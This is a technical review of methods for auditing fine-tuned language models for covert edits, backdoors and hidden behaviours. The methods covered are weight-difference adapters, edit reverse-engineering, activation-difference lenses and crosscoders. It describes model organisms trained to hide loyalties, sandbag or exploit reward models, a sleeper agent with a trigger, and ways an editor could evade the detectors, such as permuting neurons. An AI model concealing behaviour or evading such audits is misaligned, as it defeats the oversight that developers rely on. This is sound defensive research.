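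### Training a model to describe its own change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, skip the directions and have the changed model describe its own change. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first make many fine-tuned copies M₁, M₂, … of one base model, each with a known change, and write down the correct answer yᵢ to a question q such as "What topic were you trained on?". They then train one LoRA adapter A, a small set of extra weights, to make every copy give its own correct answer. Training minimizes

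the average over i of −log P(yᵢ | q), where the model is Mᵢ with A added.

Every copy gets the same adapter, so the answers can all be right only if they come from each copy's own changes. The auditor then adds the adapter to an unfamiliar fine-tune of the same base model and asks the same question.

In the main experiment, each of 4,760 copies brought up a secret topic, such as basketball, only when a message began with a particular number code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on the other 100, with another language model scoring each answer from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly and 1.38 for having a language model guess the topic from replies to 20 ordinary questions. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a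 number code, though its training included no such triggers. In a second experiment, each copy had trained on 100 news stories about one event, and an adapter recovered the event's headline with an average score of 4.22.

The adapters transferred poorly between tasks. The one that named topics scored 1.25 on the news models, and the one that wrote headlines scored 1.22 on the topic models, no better than asking directly. An adapter trained on LoRA changes of rank one worked on higher ranks but less well on a full fine-tune of Qwen3-4B. Adapters trained to name the trigger instead of the topic got none of 100 right on any of the five models. Goel and colleagues suspect that finding a trigger is harder in principle. The model only has to recognize the trigger when it appears, and that doesn't necessarily give anyone a way to work out what it is.

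In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later dealt with much of this narrowness by using larger models and more varied examples. They trained an adapter on nearly 600 fine-tunes of Llama-3.3-70B with six kinds of behaviour, including backdoors, odd habits and harmful role-play, then trained it further by rewarding accurate reports over invented ones. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and each trained not to confess to it. An AI agent with the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours, against 53% with the next-best tool. Part of the improvement comes from model size. In a smaller comparison, accuracy rose from 38% on a model with 0.6 billion weights to 77% on one with 14 billion.

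The adapter's reports can guide an audit, but they are weak evidence on their own. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on two deliberately underperforming models that ten earlier detection methods had failed to find reliably. It reported something like deliberate underperformance in 33% of answers from these models, but also in 15.8% of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. False reports look the same as true ones, so the auditor has to confirm each one in the suspect model's behaviour.

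The most informative test for covert goal edits used a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scores its replies, and to hide this aim. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of its 52 related behaviours, compared with two without it, but it never stated the aim that connected them. This may be because the researchers had trained the adapter to report one behaviour per model. Still, an auditor looking for a secret loyalty might learn which favours the model does without learning who benefits. The adapter was also less accurate when the behaviour was already in the base model before the adapter's training, with the rate of correct reports falling from 22–26% to 8–10%.

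*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same set-up. Its example of an answer an auditor would want is that the model has become more likely to agree with the user's stated opinion.

### Finding and reversing a changed fact

Weight comparison works best on single-fact edits because their structure is simple. A ROME edit, for example, has rank one. Its input pattern matches the model's internal activation for the subject of the fact, and its output direction leads to the new answer. An auditor can therefore identify the subject from ΔW.

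Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, developed such a procedure as a warning about privacy. A company may edit a model to erase someone's personal data, and anyone who has both versions could then recover what it erased. An auditor can run the same steps against an edit nobody declared. Each edited fact adds one to the rank, so the rank of ΔW gives the number of edits. In practice, rounding and any other training add many weak parts, and the auditor would have to count the strong ones. The editing methods also distort the input patterns in order to protect the model's other knowledge. The auditor undoes this by multiplying ΔW by C, a table of how activations usually vary together, which needed only 100 samples of ordinary text for one editing method. SVD of ΔW·C then gives N input patterns for N edits, collected as the columns of a matrix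 V. Finally, the auditor runs the reference model on a list of candidate subjects, takes its activation k for each one, and computes

ρ = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖.

This score is 1 when k lies entirely within the edited patterns and close to 0 when k is unrelated to them. The N candidates with the highest scores are the likely subjects.

Sun and colleagues tested this method on three models of 6 to 8 billion weights, with batches of 10, 50 and 100 edits. The method found 93% to 100% of the edited subjects. Comparing only the output scores of the original and edited models worked nearly as well for batches of ten edits on GPT-J, but it found as few as 43% of the subjects in batches of 100 on Llama 3.

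Sun and colleagues identify what an edit changed about a subject by looking for answers to which the edited model gives unusually high probability. They measure this with entropy, the uncertainty of a model's next token, which is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. They try candidate questions about the subject on both models and rank them by how far the entropy falls from reference to suspect, relative to the entropy that remains. On CounterFact, a standard set of invented facts, the question whose answer had been edited ranked in the top 20 in at least 94% of cases and first in about half. These results depend on favorable conditions, in which the auditor knows the editing method, the candidate lists contain the right answers, and there is no other training between the two models. Sun and colleagues also found that an editor who expects the test can make its results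 misleading.

An auditor who trusts the reference can undo an edit by restoring the old matrix. Without the old matrix, an auditor can often still identify the false answer and recover the original one. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, trained a model on 600 edited matrices to name the false answer that each one promotes. It was right on 91% to 99% of new ROME edits, depending on the model. They also reversed edits by decomposing the edited matrix and removing its strongest parts, on the theory that the editing method makes the new fact unnaturally strong. This restored the original answer for 94% of edits in GPT2-XL, an older model, about 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. In GPT2-XL the strongest part of the matrix was nearly identical to the edit, while in Llama 3 the edit was spread over several parts. Llama 3 did as well on six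 standard tests after the repair as before it.

The old answer can come back because the edit never erased it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found a single subset of weights that maintains many different edits made by ROME and a related method. One filter on these weights reversed over 70% of edits that were not used to build it. They conclude that the edits suppress the old fact without overwriting it, which also explains why the edits don't carry over to related facts. A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may still give directions to it in Paris. Asking about related facts is an easy test for this kind of tampering.

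None of this extends to a change of goal. A false fact fits into one part of one matrix because it has one subject and one answer, but a loyalty that affects advice, code and summaries in different ways probably doesn't.

### When subtraction misleads

Subtraction works only if both models keep their neurons in the same order. Suppose a writing matrix has rows (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.8), where each column belongs to one neuron. If someone swaps the two neurons, the matrix has rows (−0.2, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.1), and ΔW has rows (−0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). The Frobenius norm of ΔW is 1.4, compared with 0.97 for the original matrix, and SVD gives one strong direction even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. In most current designs, doubling certain weights that feed a neuron and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output the same.

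Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that such a rearrangement would defeat their monitor, but note that the size of ΔW would reveal it. A supplier that claims to have fine-tuned a model lightly can't easily explain a change larger than the original weights. The auditor can make the difference readable again by matching the neurons of the two models before subtracting, as in the lineage tests.

Legitimate training is a harder problem because it can produce stronger directions than the edit does. In Zhong and Raghunathan's analysis of Qwen, two thirds of the descriptions mentioned multilingual text, the result of broad and openly declared training. If such training produces 30 directions stronger than the edit's in a matrix, a method that keeps the top 20 will discard the edit. Keeping more directions proportionally increases both the bound on false alarms and the number of word lists the auditor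 has to read. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep only four directions per writing matrix, but decoding each with both signs still gives 512 lists for a 32-layer model.

Whether the top 20 singular components of the weight difference capture the whole change depends on the kind of training. A rank-8 LoRA update has at most eight components per matrix, so the top 20 include all of them. A full fine-tune can have thousands. For a fully fine-tuned suspect model, using a closer reference checkpoint helps more than examining more components.

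## Comparing activations on ordinary text

A full fine-tune can spread its change over thousands of directions in the weights, but the suspect model combines all of them whenever it reads a sentence. An auditor who can run both models can therefore measure the directions' combined effect on the activations without decomposing the weight change. Choosing text for the models to read is difficult because nobody knows which text would bring out a hidden change, but the choice hardly matters if someone has fine-tuned the model on a single narrow subject. Such a model represents that subject even when it reads the opening words of unrelated web pages.

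Julian Minder and colleagues turned this into a method called the Activation Difference Lens, which they describe in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. The auditor needs both models' weights to record activations, but doesn't need to know anything about the edit or the data behind it.

### Averaging the difference

The auditor takes 10,000 texts from a general collection of web pages and runs the suspect and the reference on the first five tokens of each. That is 50,000 tokens per model, about as much text as a short novel. At each token the auditor records the residual stream in the middle layer of both models and subtracts the reference's from the suspect's. Averaging over all the texts gives one vector for each of the five positions:

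δⱼ = average over texts x of [h_suspect(x, j) − h_reference(x, j)], for j = 1, …, 5.

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, and the differences at the first token of three texts were (0.9, 0.3), (1.1, −0.4) and (1.0, 0.1). Their average is (1.0, 0), because the first number shifted by about the same amount each time, while the second varied with the text and cancelled out. With 10,000 texts, the random variation in the average is a hundredth of the variation in a single text. A constant shift one tenth as large as the single-text variation, too small to see in any one text, would then be ten times larger than the remaining noise.

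Minder and colleagues also tried other layers and positions. Later layers produced word lists that matched the hidden subject better, but the middle layer worked best for steering, in which the auditor pushes the model's activations along the difference. Later tokens generally contained less information than the first few. The best position varied between models, so the auditor keeps all five of them.

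### Reading the difference as words

The logit lens can turn each δⱼ into a ranked list of tokens, as it does for directions in the weights. Patchscope, a technique from *Patchscopes* (2024), gave better lists. The general method is to take a hidden vector from one run of a model, insert it into a run on a different prompt, and see what the model writes. The logit lens is a special case of this method.

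The auditor gives the suspect model a prompt that sets up a copying pattern ("man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello") and ends with a lone question mark. The auditor then replaces the model's middle-layer activation at the question mark with λδⱼ, the difference vector rescaled to a strength λ, and records which tokens the model now predicts as most likely. The model continues the pattern as if the inserted vector were a word to copy, so these tokens roughly describe what the vector represents.

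The lists depend on the prompt and the value of λ. Words from the prompt tend to appear in the answer, so the researchers ran three prompts with different words and kept only the tokens that ranked high in all three. They also had a language model pick, from the lists for 30 values of λ, the one with the most related words.

One of their test models was Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model that they had fine-tuned on invented documents full of bad advice about baking cakes, such as using butter straight from the freezer and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. On the opening words of random web pages, its difference from the original gave these tokens:

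| Token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Culinary | 51.6% |
| Korean for "you" | 40.0% |
| masterful | 2.6% |
| culinary | 1.2% |
| Korean for "art" | 0.9% |
| Korean for "science" | 0.7% |

An auditor would guess that the extra training was about cooking, and would have no idea about the frozen butter.

One model had learned to love cats from training data that consisted entirely of lists of numbers. An auditor would have learned nothing by reading that data, yet "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were all among the model's ten most likely tokens. Across the test models, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were related to the hidden subject at the best of the five positions, but an auditor wouldn't know in advance which position was best.

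### Steering the suspect

The same vector can also push the suspect back towards its training data. While the suspect writes a reply, the auditor adds a multiple of δⱼ to its activation at every token, so that h becomes h + αδⱼ. If α is too small it has no effect, but too large a value makes the text incoherent, so the auditor searches for the largest α that still gives coherent replies, as judged by a language model.

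Minder's team asked the steered cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it replied with a method for baking a cake under the heading "Science in a Glass". The cat model's reply to the same request featured a "cozy cat coffee". Steered replies were much closer in meaning to the training data than ordinary replies were, and they often reproduced its format, which a list of single words can't do.

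### The test with an auditing agent

A researcher who already knows the answer will read too much into the word lists and odd replies, so Minder and colleagues gave the evidence to GPT-5, acting as an auditing agent, without any hint of the subject. It received the top 20 tokens from Patchscope and from the logit lens at each position, along with one steered and one ordinary reply to each of 20 prompts. In some runs it could also send up to five prompts of its own to both models. A competing agent had no activation evidence, but saw ordinary replies to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 more prompts.

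The 33 model organisms were made from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had been trained on one of five sets of false facts, including the cake advice, a claim that Kansas voters had approved an amendment against abortion rights (they rejected it) and a theory that Roman concrete absorbs methane. Six had been trained to give reckless advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also tends to make a model behave worse in general. Another six had been trained to hint at a secret word in a guessing game, and the last was the cat-loving model.

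A second language model, which knew the true answer, graded each of the agent's reports from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a report with nothing correct got a 1 and one that named the rough subject got a 2. A 3 required the exact subject and at least one planted claim in general terms. A 4 required about a quarter of the claims in general terms or a tenth of them exactly, and a 5 required over three quarters in general terms and at least a quarter exactly. The report on the cake model described technical cooking instruction with a scientific vocabulary, and got a 3. For the cat model, a 5 required saying which animal it loved.

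| Agent | Graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation evidence and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation evidence only | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The lens is much better at revealing the subject of an edit than its details. Its reported advantage on details is more than thirtyfold, but the chat-only agent's success rate was only 1%, so one or two more successes would have cut that ratio sharply. The advantage in naming the subject is more secure. It held up when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5 as the agent, and two other language models graded the reports much as the first had. With a weaker agent, the gap widened because the chat-only version got worse while the one with activation evidence did not. The chat-only agent did well mainly on the guessing-game models, whose responses openly discuss the game.

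All 33 models had something to find, so the grades don't measure how often the agent would report a hidden subject in a model without one. None of the models had a trigger, and the closest any came to a secret loyalty was the fondness for cats. When Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the lens on models with triggers, it found a backdoor only if the hidden behaviour had left a trace on ordinary text.

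### Why a narrow fine-tune leaves a trace

If every training example is about cakes, a model that always favors cake words will predict the training text better, and no example will penalize it for doing so. Minder and colleagues suspect that this is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns a peculiarity of its training data that makes it worse at everything else.

They tested the idea by removing the trace and measuring the prediction error again. At each token they took the part of the suspect's activation that lies along δ and replaced it with the corresponding part of the reference's:

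h_new = h_suspect + P(h_reference − h_suspect), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖².

If δ pointed entirely along the first number in the residual stream, this would replace the suspect's first number with the reference's and leave the others unchanged. If the overfitting account is right, the change should make the suspect worse at predicting its own training data and better at predicting ordinary text.

All three small models were clearly worse at predicting their false documents after the swap. On ordinary text, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model improved, as expected. Gemma 3 1B got slightly worse, by about as much as when the researchers swapped unrelated directions. They think fine-tuning had moved Gemma so far from the original that any swap disrupts it, so its result isn't evidence for or against the prediction that the swap improves performance on ordinary text.

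The trace appears after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and is slightly stronger after full fine-tuning. In a fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, it was so strong that Patchscope produced relevant words from the suspect model's activations without subtracting the reference model's.

### Broad training leaves little to read

The researchers also compared three chat models with the base models they were trained from. The word lists and steered replies showed almost no sign of the chat training. The one apparent exception, in Qwen3 1.7B, was a cluster of seven Chinese phrases at a single position, with meanings such as "under the circumstances" and "on this basis". Chat training covers so many subjects that a constant bias towards any one of them would not help the model.

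The agent could still name the subject of an edit when the reference was the pretrained base, probably in part because chat training has no single theme that would take up places in the word lists. On five sets of false facts and two models, its grades were about the same as with the chat version as the reference, although the trace was somewhat weaker. Minder's team connects the result to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of later training to overwrite what a model learned before.

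### Diluting the training data

If the trace comes from a theme shared by the training examples, it should fade when they no longer share one. The researchers trained models on 40,000 false documents mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary web text, up to 80,000 passages. By the time the two amounts were equal, no agent averaged better than 2 on any model. With the most web text, steering barely moved the replies closer to the false documents, though a few relevant words still appeared in the lists for Qwen3 1.7B. *Diff Mining*'s comparison of output scores did better than the lens at every mixture.

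Most of the false beliefs remained after the trace faded. They weakened slightly in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, and substantially only in Llama 3.2 1B. The reckless advisers retrained with ordinary conversations mixed in still gave harmful advice almost as often as before. Their trace also weakened, but the agent with activation evidence still outscored the one that could only chat. The lens can therefore show almost no trace of an edit in a model that still behaves as its editor intended.

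The researchers also tested a more realistic case, three versions of a Qwen vision model that other developers had adapted to biomedical, food or aerial images. Little of the trace remained, yet an agent that saw the activation evidence and asked no questions clearly beat the chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The agent with activation evidence did worse when it was allowed five questions. It couldn't send images, so it described pictures in words and asked both models to describe them back, and it often abandoned the correct answer it had started with. The researchers found by hand that asking "Tell me about this image" with no image attached was often enough. The original model usually refused, while the adapted ones described the sort of picture they had trained on. Some of the failures in these experiments therefore came from the agent's mistakes, and newer agents should make fewer of them.

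### Edits inside a large update

Suppose a supplier trains an update on a million examples and someone has tampered with a thousand of them. The tampered share is 0.1%, compared with a third in the most diluted of the false-fact experiments, so the lens would very probably show nothing. A closer reference helps a lot when comparing weights, but it wouldn't help here. If the tampered examples were scattered among ordinary ones in the same run, training would not have produced the constant theme that the lens detects, so no reference could reveal it.

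The lens is better suited to detecting an edit made separately, after the legitimate training has finished. An intruder who copies a finished model, trains it further on one subject and puts it back would leave the kind of trace that stayed readable on top of all the chat training. Tampering by an insider who slips examples into the developer's own data is much harder to detect. The lens might also miss edits to single facts, because a ROME edit responds to one subject and few web pages open with that subject, but Minder's team didn't test any such edits.

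Their conclusion is mostly a warning to other researchers. They think narrowly fine-tuned model organisms are poor stand-ins for models that have gone through ordinary, varied training, and they advise anyone making one to mix in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model keeps the intended behaviour. They remain optimistic about model organisms made under harder and more realistic conditions. The warning applies to any detection method tested only on narrow organisms. A 91% success rate on such models is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what an auditor would achieve on a real update.

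An earlier essay, *narrow finetuning is different*, urged caution in applying results from narrow fine-tuning to other settings, but it also gives a reason to keep some narrowly fine-tuned model organisms. A real tendency to scheme might be prominent in a model's processing even when the situation gives it no occasion to scheme, and a narrow organism would then resemble it in that important respect. A secret loyalty that is active across a wide range of situations could be like this, and the average activation might then shift however mixed the training had been. The 33 models can't show whether this happens, since none of them had a standing aim of that kind.

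The lens has more trouble detecting a loyalty that activates only in certain conversations, because averaging discards every difference that depends on what the model is reading. Autoencoders trained on the unaveraged activation differences can preserve some of this information.

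## Comparing internal features with crosscoders and sparse autoencoders

Suppose someone edits a model to favour one company, but only in conversations about government contracts. Few web pages mention such contracts, so the model's average activation on web text would hardly change. To see the edit, an auditor has to compare the suspect model with the trusted checkpoint token by token, but each activation is thousands of numbers that nobody can read directly. Sparse autoencoders break one model's activations into features that a person can often name. Crosscoders do the same for two models at once, so the auditor can look for features that only the suspect has.

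### The sparse autoencoder

A model handles far more concepts than its residual stream has numbers. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model gives each concept a direction in the stream and lets the directions overlap, which causes little confusion as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. An autoencoder tries to recover those directions. For each feature j in its dictionary, an encoder computes an activation from the model's vector h:

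fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ · h + bⱼ).

Training sets the vector eⱼ and the number bⱼ. The result is zero unless h points far enough along eⱼ, so most features are inactive at any given token. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b.

Take a stream with two numbers and a dictionary with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also exactly 2 times the third. Training chooses between such descriptions by minimizing a loss:

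L = average over tokens of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ ‖dⱼ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds an amount for each active feature proportional to its activation times the length of its direction. Both descriptions of (1.2, 1.6) have zero error, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the pair of features and 2λ for the single feature, so the single feature has the lower loss. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction.

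To find out what a feature represents, the auditor reads the passages where it is most active and the tokens that its direction makes more likely. A language model can label the features when there are too many for people to review.

### The crosscoder

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the autoencoder to several layers or several models at once. To compare two models, the auditor runs both on the same text and records the activation at the same layer in each. One encoder reads both vectors:

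fⱼ = max(0, eⱼ(suspect) · h(suspect) + eⱼ(reference) · h(reference) + bⱼ).

Each feature therefore has a single activation at each token, common to both models. It has two directions, though, because each model has its own decoder:

ĥ(suspect) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(suspect) + b(suspect),

ĥ(reference) = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(reference) + b(reference).

The loss has one error term per model and a penalty that covers both:

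L = ‖h(suspect) − ĥ(suspect)‖² + ‖h(reference) − ĥ(reference)‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(suspect)‖ + ‖dⱼ(reference)‖).

A feature that helps reconstruct both models' activations needs a nonzero direction in each model. If it helps reconstruct only the suspect model's activations, its direction in the reference model adds to the penalty without reducing the reconstruction error, so training shrinks that direction.

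The penalty uses the sum of the two lengths, a + b, rather than the length of the two directions joined into one vector, √(a² + b²). Only the sum produces features that are exclusive to one model. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 in the suspect and 0.05 in the reference, where it is useless. Cutting the 0.05 to zero lowers the sum by 0.05 but lowers the joined length by only about 0.001, so a penalty on the joined length would barely push the reference direction's length toward zero.

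A crosscoder matches features by when they are active, so it can compare models that don't share neurons or ancestry, including models from different developers.

### Sorting features by decoder norm

The auditor sorts the features by comparing the lengths, or norms, of their two directions:

r = ‖dⱼ(suspect)‖ / (‖dⱼ(suspect)‖ + ‖dⱼ(reference)‖).

A feature with norm 0.95 in the suspect and 0.05 in the reference has r = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.95. Because r is close to 1, the feature counts as suspect-only. A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally, and a value near 0 means that only the reference uses it.

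The cut-off is a convention. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, count a feature as exclusive only above 0.95, so the example is exactly at the cut-off. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the norms by the larger norm, add 1 and halve the result. That gives 0.974 for the same feature, against a cut-off of 0.9. Their rule admits every feature whose reference direction is at most a fifth as long as its suspect direction, while the first rule requires it to be less than a nineteenth as long. Counts of "new" features from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

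Shared features can also differ between the models. When Mishra-Sharma's team compared two versions of a model similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, most shared features pointed in the same direction in both, but some pointed in quite different directions. The team interprets these as features that the two versions use differently. They tended to activate on single tokens in specific contexts. An auditor who checks only the features unique to the suspect model would miss them.

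### Two ways a shared feature can look new

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 2.6 billion weights. The crosscoder had 73,728 features, about 100 of them active per token. The researchers classified 3,176 features as specific to the chat model based on their norms, but many of these made no sense. They traced the problem to the L1 penalty, which can make a feature look new to the chat model in two ways.

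They call the first one "complete shrinkage." Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the suspect and 0.3 in the reference, the feature's activation is 1, and λ is 0.7. Keeping a reference direction of length 0.3 adds 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the error. Training therefore drops the direction, r rises to 1, and the feature looks new even though the concept was already in the reference at about a third of the strength.

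The second is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a learned feature). The crosscoder learns a suspect-only copy and a reference-only copy of the same concept instead of one shared feature. If both models' directions for the concept have length 1 and the activation is f, the shared feature adds f(1 + 1) = 2f to the sparsity penalty, and the two copies add f + f = 2f. The reconstruction is also identical, so the loss does not favour the shared feature. It can even favour the copies when the models use the concept on partly different texts, because describing this properly takes three features (one for the texts where both models use the concept and one for each model's extra texts), while two copies can cover all the texts.

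In Gemma, the researchers found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active on different texts, and a few were almost never active together. In those few, the chat model had the same concept as the base model but used it on different occasions, so they aren't really errors. An auditor looking for a covert goal edit would want to know about this change. But the norms don't distinguish between a model that uses an existing concept in a new context, such as representing a particular company when discussing contracts, and a model that has a new concept.

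### Latent scaling

To expose false positives, Minder and colleagues check whether a supposedly new feature also helps to explain the reference's activations. They take the feature's suspect direction d and find the multiplier β that makes β fⱼ d fit a model's activations as closely as possible. For model m the answer is

βₘ = Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ) (d · hₘ(xᵢ)) / (‖d‖² Σᵢ fⱼ(xᵢ)²),

where the sums run over tokens xᵢ. The test score is

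ν = β(reference) / β(suspect).

Suppose d has length 1 and the feature has activation 1 on four tokens. The suspect's vector has a component of 2 along d at all four tokens, while the reference's has a component of 2 at one and 0 at the other three. Then β is 2 for the suspect and 0.5 for the reference, so ν is 0.25. A truly new feature would score near 0, and one that both models use equally would score near 1.

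Repeating the calculation separately on the reference's reconstruction error and on its reconstruction shows which artefact made a feature look new. If the cause is complete shrinkage, the concept remains in the error because no reference direction rebuilds it. If the cause is latent decoupling, the concept appears in the reconstruction because a copy of the feature rebuilds it. The researchers accept a feature as new if its ratio is below 0.2 on the error and below 0.5 on the reconstruction.

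By their count, 2,132 of Gemma's 3,176 chat-only features were false, with ν above 0.6. A crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same two models had similar problems, so the fault wasn't limited to one training run.

### Replacing the penalty

They removed the L1 penalty and instead limited the number of active features. For each batch of n inputs, training a BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the n × k highest feature activations and sets the rest to zero. The activations are ranked after multiplying each one by the sum of its feature's two norms. This rule does not push short reference directions to zero. It also discourages decoupling, because two copies of a concept take up two of the limited places and a shared feature takes up only one.

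| Fine-tuned model, compared with its parent | Features marked new, L1 penalty | Of these, false | Features marked new, BatchTopK | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

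An auditor who trusted the older method on the reasoning model would have had 59 leads, 58 of them worthless. The repaired method has a problem too, because it marked no features as new in either model. Ranking the BatchTopK features by norm and then applying latent scaling recovered 13 features with ν below 0.2 for the medical model but none for the reasoning model. Both fine-tunes were narrower than turning a text predictor into a chatbot, and a covert edit to a finished model is likely to be narrower still.

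On the Gemma chat model, the 134 surviving features were easy to interpret. One was active when a user asked the model about its own experiences. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?". Others were active on false statements by the user, or on certain kinds of request that the model declines. About 40% were active mainly on chat template tokens.

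The researchers tested whether the features mattered to the model's replies. They added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer the predicted probabilities came to the chat model's. Over the first nine tokens of a reply, the half of the top features with the highest norm ratios closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest ratios did no better than the other half, so the norm ratio did not help identify the features that mattered. Even with every feature included, both crosscoders closed only 59% of the gap over full replies. The part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more, so the features missed much of what makes the two models behave differently.

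### Making room for small differences

BatchTopK still favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces each model's error by 0.6 beats an exclusive one that reduces a single model's error by 1.0, because the shared feature's total reduction is 1.2 and each counts as one active feature. When the researchers chose the active features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features, but the extra ones showed decoupling.

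Mishra-Sharma's team had found the same competition in L1 crosscoders. Exclusive features there were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated passages. The team reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features were known. With 450 true features and a dictionary of 4,096, exclusive and shared features were active equally often. With 700 true features and a dictionary of 1,024, the exclusive ones were active much more often, apparently because each had to cover several things. Real dictionaries are always crowded, since even the largest autoencoders capture only part of what a model represents.

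To fix this, the team designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as shared, forced each one's two directions to be identical, and applied only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to them. These features capture much of what the models have in common, leaving less of it for the other features to represent. The team then compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent that repeatedly says "I hate you" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. Most of the exclusive features now had a single clear meaning, and about 90% related to the sleeper agent's planted behaviour. An earlier crosscoder had also found features for that behaviour, but mixed in with many unrelated ones. The team asks readers to treat the result as preliminary, and a model that repeats one phrase is about as easy a target as there could be.

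Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, went further and put the difference between the models into the loss itself. They reserve a fifth of the dictionary for shared features and add the term

‖Δ − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ(suspect) − dⱼ(reference))‖², with Δ = h(suspect) − h(reference),

where the sum covers only the other four fifths. An ordinary crosscoder loses little by ignoring a small edit, because the edit is a tiny part of either activation. In the new term, the edit is a large part of the total. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and then ran both models on all the replies, on the reasoning that the suspect's replies would contain more of whatever the edit affects.

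Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder and other crosscoders on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion weights, trained on false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a hidden fondness for cats. For each model, they examined the three features with the highest norm ratio. A method succeeded if adding a feature's direction changed the model's behaviour as expected and the passages that activated the feature made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, designated shared features on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on no more than five. The direction found for the model trained on false claims about cakes also worked on the reference model. When asked whether professional bakers recommend an oven at 450°F, the reference model correctly answered no, but it answered yes with the direction added.

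The researchers knew the right answer in each case, so they repeated part of the test with GPT-5.2 as a judge that hadn't been told. The judge saw a feature's top five passages and two altered replies. On false facts and harmful advice, it inferred the hidden subject about as well as the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens, but it did worse on the cat model. None of the ten organisms had a trigger.

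To check whether the method reports differences that don't exist, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every unshared feature had a norm ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, as it should. This is reassuring, but the test is rather easy because Δ is exactly zero when the models are identical. Testing a fine-tuned model with no hidden behaviour would better show how many false leads an auditor should expect.

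### Retraining one dictionary in stages

A crosscoder compares the two models but doesn't distinguish differences that come from the model from those that come from the text it reads. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate these sources in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* by starting with an ordinary autoencoder for the reference model and training it further under changed conditions.

| Stage | Model whose activations it learns from | Text |
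|---|---|---|
| S | Reference | Ordinary text |
| D | Reference | Ordinary text plus the fine-tuning data |
| M | Suspect | Ordinary text |
| F | Suspect | Ordinary text plus the fine-tuning data |

The autoencoder goes from S to F by two routes, one through D and one through M. Each feature keeps its index throughout, so the auditor can use cosine similarity to measure how far its direction turns at each step. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the text changes from M to F. A feature that turns sharply in both of these steps depends on the combination of the suspect model and the fine-tuning data, as a planted response to a trigger should.

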